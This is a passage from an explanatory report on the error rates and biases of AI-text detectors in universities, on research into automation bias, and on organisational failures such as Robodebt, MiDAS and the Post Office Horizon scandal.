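Epoch AI tested the versions of the same three commercial products that were available in June 2026, using their default verdicts. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages. That was about 10% of the fiction, compared with the 0.3% that Jabarian and Imas found for novels. Their excerpts came from older books and Epoch AI's from published short fiction, and the software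 had probably changed as well, so a buyer can't assume that a good result for one version will hold for the next.

The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are closer to student work. On applications from before ChatGPT, the strictest GPTZero setting flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. These figures count only verdicts of "AI", but both products can also return "mixed" (partly human and partly AI). In the 2022 applications, which were due the day after ChatGPT came out, counting "mixed" verdicts as well raises Pangram's share of wrongly flagged essays from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the share of applicants with at least one such essay from 0.5% to 11.9%. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion would therefore suspect many more honest students.

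Some results are worse. Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, a news report on an analysis in the journal Nature, mentions a 2025 study in which GPTZero flagged about 16% of human essays. The report does not say which version the researchers used or how they knew that people had written the essays, so the result is hard to compare with those of the larger tests. It also describes Lauren Jager, a chemistry student in Idaho who wrote her PhD application essays without AI. Several online detectors classified them as almost entirely AI-generated, and she rewrote her statement in a less polished style until its score fell.

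### What zero errors can prove

A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 passages may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − *p*)^495, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.6%. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.6% with 95% confidence, but it is quite compatible with a rate of 0.3%. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of passages.

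The passages were not fully independent, though, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because each author supplied five. Suppose a detector either flags everything an author writes or flags nothing. Four of the five passages would then add no information, and the test would amount to 99 observations with an upper limit of about 3%. The truth is probably in between. If *r* is the correlation between a detector's errors on two passages by the same author, then

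effective number of passages = 495 ÷ (1 + 4*r*)

A correlation of 0.25 would halve the effective sample size to about 248 and raise the upper limit to 1.2%. Errors on the admissions essays showed little sign of clustering on particular applicants, which is some reason to think the real limit is nearer 0.6% than 3%.

These results apply to writers like the 99 in the sample. A larger sample of professional authors would narrow the range for that group but would still provide little evidence about first-year students.

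### Setting a cap on false positives

Sample size also limits how a university can use the policy cap on false positives that Jabarian and Imas propose. A cap allows a fair comparison between products, because a false positive rate of 0.5% means the same thing on any two detectors, while a score of 0.7 may not.

A 0.5% cap on the false positive rate allows nine false flags among 1,992 human passages. Pangram was the only detector that could meet this cap without missing much more AI text. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, which allows no false flags in a sample this size, and Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. Pangram separated the human and AI passages in this sample impressively well, but the result doesn't establish that its false positive rate is as low as 0.01%. Confirming that would take about 30,000 independent human passages without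 a false flag.

Adjusting a detector's threshold can help meet a cap on false positives only if it changes the false positive rate. GPTZero's rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, so a university could not meet a 0.5% cap with any threshold in that range. GPTZero and Originality.ai detected much more AI text when the cap was 1%. The free classifier missed most AI text under every cap.

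Jabarian and Imas do not expect their results to last, since detectors, AI models and the ways people use them all keep changing. They recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

### Writing that AI may have touched

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, which are the easiest case because they are entirely human. Of the 336 more difficult abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%.

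Those later figures are not false positive rates, since nobody knows which authors had used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology ones. Karr and colleagues found higher scores in texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, and they warn universities to expect more flags outside the sciences. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which suggests that theological prose alone is not enough to trigger a flag. AI use seems the likelier explanation for much of the rise, although human style may also have changed since 2015.

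Karr and colleagues then asked an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Karr and colleagues treat this rewriting as a stand-in for editing that a university might permit, and conclude that using detectors punishes honest students.

That conclusion is only partly right. The instructions were to make the text sound more human, with at least some changes, and did not limit the model to correcting grammar, so a detector that flags the result has correctly picked up AI wording. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero about 85%, higher rates than for rewritten abstracts. But a lecturer with a single flagged text cannot tell whether the student had a machine polish an argument or supply one.

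Changing the threshold is unlikely to solve this. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would leave light AI assistance mostly unflagged. In tests by Karr and colleagues, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of rewrites flagged among the newer abstracts only from 85% to 80%. They did not try very strict thresholds, so a strict cap might do better. Correcting grammar may be safer for students than rewriting. Turnitin says that corrections by Grammarly and similar checkers usually did not trigger flags in its own tests, but text from Grammarly's generative features probably will.

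Detectors also miss AI text, at rates that depend on the prompt. When Epoch AI gave three recent AI models a prompt of a few words, the three detectors each missed at most two of 297 passages. When it showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for something new in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and the detectors missed 24% to 29% of it. Software that rewrites AI text to disguise it also lowers detection rates, drastically for some products.

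The results for the two detectors that appear in all four studies look contradictory only if the texts are treated as the same kind.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2020, at a threshold of 0.5 (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Human passages from before 2022 (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
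| Admissions essays from before ChatGPT, "AI" verdicts only (Isley and colleagues) | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25, AI use unknown (Karr and colleagues) | 15% | 9% |
| Abstracts rewritten by AI (Karr and colleagues) | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| AI text imitating an author (Epoch AI) | 90% | 89% |

Universities now receive coursework of all these kinds. The top four rows are the best guide to how often a good detector flags students who used no AI. The rewritten abstracts are a better guide for students who used AI only to improve their wording. These students are many times more likely to be flagged.

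### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence that error rates differ between groups of writers is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays by non-native English speakers, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native speakers were Chinese students, and the two groups differed in age, country and task as well as language, so the comparison alone could not show what caused the gap.

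*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that when the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the Chinese students' essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more. These results pointed to limited vocabulary, which makes wording more predictable, as a cause of the false positives. They also meant that students could make their writing look less suspicious by using AI.

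Newer detectors do much better on the same essays. When Al Ali and colleagues ran them through Plagramme, a commercial product, it still wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 Chinese students' essays (23.1%), but none of the American ones. Predictable wording no longer seems to be the reason, because Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with entropy. Al Ali and colleagues could not identify another cause.

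A study of Czech essays found no consistent bias against non-native writers. Their essays had higher entropy than those of native schoolchildren, apparently because mistakes in Czech's complicated grammar made the words harder to predict. Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the admissions data, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had submitted English-test scores. However, there were so few false positives before ChatGPT that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Applicants to a selective master's programme also probably write better English than many first-year students.

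Polished English does not protect a writer from every detector. In the study by Park and colleagues, after professional editors revised the manuscripts, the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, consistent with the 2023 experiment, but that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing, though the mixed result does not obviously help the company. The newer studies suggest that the bias found in 2023 is much smaller in good commercial detectors, but that a university should still check for it in the one it uses.

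### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations and suspect that a formal or formulaic style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley tested the idea by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums on similar subjects.

Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on roughly 33,000 posts, each cut to 300 words. The detector still flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums, compared with 1.2% of the others. Perplexity and burstiness were both slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, so low values of these measures do not explain the gap.

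This is weak evidence about current detectors. Nobody verified who was autistic, and some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so AI may have written a few of them. The detector is a bigger problem. Jabarian and Imas found that a similar free classifier, also trained on GPT-2 text, flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold of 0.5. Different kinds of text can hardly explain such a gap, and the two studies may have set up the classifier or read its output differently. The result is a reason to test current products on autistic students' work, but it doesn't show whether Newby's autism affected his Turnitin score.

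Some groups may also face more false accusations for reasons unrelated to software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, and a teacher can accuse a student without using a detector.

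### What Turnitin says about its own detector

None of the four tests of Pangram and GPTZero included Turnitin, the product in the Adelphi case, so Turnitin's published error rates rest mainly on the company's own testing. Turnitin reports a false positive rate of under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". A fully human document contains no AI writing, so this presumably means that the company counts a human document as a false positive only if the detector scores it above 20%.

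Before each update, Turnitin checks its false positive rate on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. With that many papers, the measured rate is unlikely to be far off by chance, but the papers may not resemble the work of a particular university's students. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* summarises a Turnitin white paper from August 2023, which gave a false positive rate of 0.7% on 800,000 papers from before 2019. The detector flagged 84.2% of AI-written documents in a separate set of about 7,000.

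Turnitin is less clear about its error rate for individual sentences. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing*, chief product officer Annie Chechitelli puts the false positive rate at around 4%, but she defines this as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which is a different measure. The white paper put the rate for sentences at 0.2%, but the two figures may not be comparable. Chechitelli adds that the errors are more common in documents that mix human and AI writing, and that 54% of them are right next to AI-written text.

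Turnitin's assurances are sometimes stronger than its figures allow. In another post, *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli writes that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". A low false positive rate alone cannot justify that confidence, because the reliability of a flag also depends on the share of submissions that contain AI writing. The same post acknowledges that false positives happen and asks instructors to give students the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear. Turnitin's help page *AI Writing Detection* says that the model may misidentify both human and AI text.

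Turnitin's FAQ lists three features that can cause false positives: little variation in structure, literal repetition, and paraphrase that adds no new ideas. A weak but honest essay could easily have all three. The software requires at least 300 words of prose, but a fault let it score shorter submissions for nine days in December 2023, according to Turnitin's release notes, *AI writing detection model*. Turnitin also reports there that the detector initially produced more false positives in the first and last few sentences of documents, where students often write in generic terms. The company changed its method in May 2023 to reduce them.

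Turnitin has updated the detector repeatedly since then, most recently with a new architecture for English in October 2026. It does not recalculate old reports, so each still shows the score from the model in use at the time, and resubmitting the same file may produce a different score. Anyone who relies on a published error rate needs to check that it applies to the version that produced the report.

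Turnitin says that it included second-language learners, students from diverse colleges and less common subjects in its training data to minimise bias. This was sensible, but we would need separate false positive rates for those groups to know whether it worked, and Turnitin's FAQ gives only a single rate for everyone.

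## Why people accept a machine's wrong judgement

Experiments since the 1990s have found that people often follow a machine's wrong answer even when they have the evidence to correct it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, some better supported than others.

### The flight-simulation experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment on automation bias, which compared people who had a computerised assistant with people who did not. According to Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an assistant that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong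 instructions on another six. The students knew that the assistant could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the assistant missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Those with the assistant also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

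The assistant still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events that it handled properly. The trade-press article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated the experiment as an alarming sign about modern cockpits. That is reasonable for the 12 events the assistant got wrong, but an airline would also have to consider its benefit on the other 88.

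On average, the students thought the assistant announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can rely on a tool too much even when they underestimate its accuracy.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist gave professional pilots the wrong engine to shut down during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with only 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

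### Two ways to measure a machine's influence

One measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement:

overturn rate = correct first judgements reversed after wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements followed by wrong advice

Suppose a lecturer reads 100 essays, decides who wrote each one, and then sees a detector's results. In ten cases the lecturer is right and the detector is wrong. If the lecturer switches to the detector's answer in four of those ten, the overturn rate is 40%. Some researchers divide by all the cases instead, which gives 4% here. That figure shows how common the problem is across all cases, but it depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong, so it is a poor way to compare studies that used different tools.

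In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI model's estimates on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right the first time switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, the AI's correct estimate led an expert to correct an initial mistake. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including many in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that overturned a correct judgement must be higher.

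However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Estimates by eye of the proportion of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who says 24% in one session could say 27% in the next. None of the experts did the task twice without the AI, so the experiment cannot separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence.

When the judgement is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

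weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a lecturer thinks AI wrote 20% of an essay, a detector gives a figure of 80%, and the lecturer settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the lecturer ignores the detector and 1 if the lecturer adopts its answer. If the lecturer moved away from the detector's figure, to 10%, the weight would be −0.17. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero.

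Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This version doesn't show the direction of the change. The lecturer who went down to 10% would get 10 ÷ (70 + 10), or about 0.13, which looks like slight agreement with the detector.

The pathologists' normalised weight averaged 0.51. According to Rosbach and colleagues, earlier research found that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But a high weight is not a fault in itself. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice this weight:

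best weight = *V*(person) ÷ (*V*(person) + *V*(adviser))

Here *V* is the average squared error. Two equally accurate estimates should get equal weight. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of the person's, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. Someone who gives it a weight of 0.5 is relying on the adviser too little.

### Saving effort

Accepting a machine's answer usually takes less work than checking it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI but actually prepared by the researchers, was correct. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to correct it.

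Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. The extra work seems to have made them more reluctant to reject a figure, whether or not it was wrong.

A bonus of only £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect, and many may already have been doing their best. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for emissions figures, where more motivation would not help much.

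Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people check less when checking is harder. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. On average, they looked at more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. They were less thorough with complex faults, which they could verify only by also intervening in the system. This drop in thoroughness was largest among students whose aid carried out the repairs for them.

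The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias and cites the emissions experiment as an example. That experiment supports a weaker claim, because the participants with more work to do were no less accurate overall.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their later judgements towards the first answer they see, even if it is irrelevant. A lecturer who has just seen a score of 100% may notice stiff phrases in an essay that would otherwise have seemed ordinary.

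Some researchers have studied this by varying when people see the AI's answer. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 experiment in which people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In a study of medical diagnosis, doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but wrong answers influenced them more. Some doctors who judged first clung to their initial opinion, and others trusted the AI too much after its answer matched theirs.

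Time pressure seems to make people rely more on the machine. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images, and the average weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The number of wrongly overturned judgements was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 percentage points to 28 with it. With so few cases, this increase may be due to chance.

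Rosbach and colleagues interpret the pathologists' movement towards the AI's estimates as anchoring. The movement alone doesn't establish this, because a sensible person also moves towards a good second opinion. But the pathologists moved towards the AI even when its estimate was worse than their own, which is better evidence for anchoring, although they gave it less weight in those cases.

### Learning to trust from early successes

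Manzey and colleagues describe how repeated good advice from an aid can lead its user to trust it more and check it less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does the user no harm, so the user checks even less. Noticing a failure reverses the process. In their second experiment, students received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and some had also seen the aid fail at the start. Failures had a stronger effect than successes.

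First impressions can also matter. In a study that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three AI suggestions all correct for half of their participants and all wrong for the rest. The two groups did equally well on the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to form a lasting impression, and participants who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

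People also come to a task already trusting or distrusting AI. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. But the design favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every one. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily make people less accurate.

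Lecturers get little feedback that would correct misplaced trust. Most never find out for certain whether a flag was right, so a false flag that nobody contests looks like another success. Trust may also come from experience with a different product. Romeo and Conti report evidence that people carry trust from one AI system to the next, but rarely from one human colleague to another.

### Divided attention

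Skitka's students had to steer while they watched the gauges. Those with an automated assistant steered no better than those without one, so if they left the gauges to it, they do not seem to have used much of the spare attention for steering. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading scans or heart traces, so divided attention is not necessary for it.

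A person can also look at the evidence without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". In their first experiment, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had skipped some of the checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed. Students who detected the error had slowed down sharply at the contradictory readings, while those who missed it had spent no longer on them than usual.

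This is a risk for any review that consists of required steps. A tired lecturer might scroll through a student's document history because the procedure requires it, and fail to notice two weeks of gradual rewriting.

### Low confidence in one's own skill

People who doubt their own ability have more reason to defer. Among the pathologists, those with more experience gave the AI less weight, as did those who had felt more confident in their unaided estimates. The differences were small. On the scale from 0 to 1, the weight fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (from under five years to five to ten, for example) and by 0.03 with each point of confidence on a five-point scale.

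Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's wrong judgement. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with an AI model's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Differences in skill also matter when comparing soldiers in training with civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier images with AI advice, cadets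 switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are out of all such trials, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with the public's 52%, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores in their analysis and still found a difference, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They suggest that military training helped, but the comparison cannot show this, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI chatbots were far more familiar, and the groups also differed in nationality.

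### Diffusion of responsibility

A person may check less carefully because the machine, or someone else, seems to be in charge. In the flight simulation, students who said that the assistant let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But the students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

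In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly either alone or in pairs, and told both members of each pair to watch for problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone. The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, so distraction may partly explain the result.

Telling people they are accountable may not stop them from accepting a machine's wrong judgement. When Mosier and colleagues told professional pilots they were accountable, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people.

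Universities divide responsibility too. At Adelphi, there was confusion over who had decided Newby's case. If two people each believe the other is deciding, neither has much reason to look for evidence that the machine is wrong.

### When people reject good advice

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, operators of the US Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War followed its wrong classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. People also reject correct output, and the results can be just as serious. Kahn and colleagues describe how the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

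Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgement. The standard reference is a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites the Dietvorst paper among others as evidence that people penalise algorithms for errors more than they penalise humans.

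The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, trusting a tool too much until it visibly fails and too little afterwards. A lecturer who has never seen a detector make a mistake might accept every flag. If the detector then flags an essay the lecturer watched a student write, the lecturer might start ignoring every flag, including the correct ones.

Kahn and colleagues found no sign that cadets were better than the public at accepting correct advice. They report that cadets failed to follow it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate people's reluctance to accept correct advice. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 44.4% of all trials is nearly 90% of the trials with correct advice. The cadets can hardly have started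 with the wrong answer that often, so the count seems to include many trials in which their first answer was already right and needed no change.

Some experiments have found that people defer to machines selectively. Romeo and Conti describe a study of decisions about teachers' contracts in which participants were more willing to act on an algorithm's low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. They followed advice that fitted a stereotype rather than deferring to the algorithm in general. A lecturer could likewise believe a flag on the work of a student they already suspected and dismiss the same flag on a favourite student's essay.

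People's opinions of a tool do not reliably predict whether they will follow it. In another study in the same review, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

### Failing to look and overriding what one has seen

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they follow it even after considering that evidence. A lecturer who reports a flagged student without opening the student's drafts shows the weak form. The bias is strong if the lecturer reads drafts that show the essay developing over two weeks and still treats the flag as decisive.

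Weak and strong automation bias call for different kinds of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high, because the person could and should have checked. They regard the strong form as undue deference, because the person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own. They argue that this compromises the person's autonomy and the duty to exercise human judgement. A university might therefore reproach the first lecturer for carelessness and the second for handing their own decision to the machine.

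It is unfair to blame a person for accepting a tool's wrong judgement if they could not realistically have used the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. They do not call an error automation bias if the workload left no time to check, or if the person followed the tool because departing from it would have put their career at risk. In those cases, more of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload or the incentives.

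Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a machine is appropriate when it matches what the machine can actually do, however confident the user feels. They are replying to the objection that strong automation bias is often rational deference. On that view, a person with little confidence in their own judgement and good experience of a machine may be right to follow it, even if it turns out to be wrong this time. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but accepts its "high risk" label because the system is usually accurate.

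The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Without such a reason, a wrong outcome does not show that someone trusted the system too much, since even the best adviser is sometimes wrong. A lecturer might have such a reason if the essay is in a style the detector is known to misjudge, or if the student has produced convincing drafts.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the pathology experiment as an example of the strong form, but it fits poorly. The experts saw the AI's estimates two weeks after making their own, which they may have forgotten by then. The same article describes a financial game that provides better evidence. Players first judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, but 44% cooperated when an AI encouraged them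 to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

The students who looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in are hard to place in either category. A computer log would show that they had opened the readings, which suggests the strong form, but they cannot have decided to override a contradiction they had not noticed. Manzey and colleagues dealt with this in their second experiment by stopping the simulation straight after the decision and asking the students what they had seen. A university investigating a wrongful finding months later could not do that. It might establish that an officer had opened a student's drafts, but not whether the officer had understood them.

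### What laboratory tasks can show about professionals

Experimenters know the right answer and control what advice people receive. When they assign people at random to different conditions, as Skitka and colleagues did, a difference in errors is good evidence that the machine caused it. Nobody can test for errors this way with an ordinary disputed essay, because its true author is unknown. The studies of pilots, radiologists and pathologists show that trained professionals also accept wrong advice from machines.

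The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to real work. Many participants were students or online workers, for whom a mistake had no serious consequences. The pathologists were experts, but there were only 28, all from an existing professional network. They were given no clinical information about the patients, and they worked against a countdown on each image, whereas in a hospital the time pressure comes from the number of cases. Lecturers have far longer than ten seconds for each essay, but may have 200 others to mark.

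Experiments also tend to include many machine errors, because researchers need enough of them to study. The flight assistant was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and the pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. A good detector makes far fewer errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Lecturers using a good detector would see false flags less often than these participants saw errors, but if the review's finding applies to them, they might accept a larger share of those flags.

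## How organisations come to act on a tool's output without checking it

An organisation can rely too much on a tool even when everyone in it behaves reasonably. Each person can have a sensible reason to think someone else has checked a flag when nobody has, as the confusion at Adelphi over who had decided Newby's case suggests.

Inquiries, audits, court cases and journalists have found similar failures on a much larger scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounts and American police forces' use of facial recognition. Some officials misled others, but the way the organisations arranged the work also caused harm by letting unchecked outputs become debts, fraud findings and arrests.

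### What the four systems computed

Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, began with pilots in 2015 and ended in 2019. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings. The software took the earnings an employer had reported to the tax office, often as a single total for the year, and divided them evenly among the fortnights. If the average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the software raised a debt.

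Robodebt averaged people's annual income across fortnights, but the law based benefits on what they actually earned in each one. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have concealed A$13,000. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) explain in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the algorithm was comparatively simple and its harms were predictable from the start.

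Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which it opened to claimants in October 2013. The software averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned that average to each week, according to the court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* on vLex. The agency also used "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules, to identify fraud, according to the 2023 appeal ruling on FindLaw.

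Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* describes how Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, made money appear to be missing from branches run by subpostmasters. The accounts were wrong, but Horizon made no prediction about who was dishonest.

Facial recognition is the only one of the four that works like an AI-text detector. The software scores how closely a suspect's photo resembles each photo in a database and returns the best matches. Somebody will be the best match even if the culprit is not in the database. If the software wrongly matches one unrelated face in 100,000, a search of ten million photos will produce about 100 false matches.

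| System | Kind of tool | What it produced | Known scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Debts based on average income | Refunds to about 381,000 people |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Findings of fraud | At least 20,000 false accusations |
| Horizon | Faulty accounts | Apparent shortfalls | About 1,000 wrongful prosecutions |
| Facial recognition | Probabilistic classifier | Possible matches | More than a dozen known wrongful arrests |

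These numbers count different things. Some of the Australians who received refunds may have owed something, because the government repaid every debt that relied even partly on averaging. Lloyd's figure for Horizon leaves out subpostmasters who repaid imaginary shortfalls but never went to court. The arrest count comes from ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Nobody knows how many searches the police ran or how many other arrests were wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate from the count.

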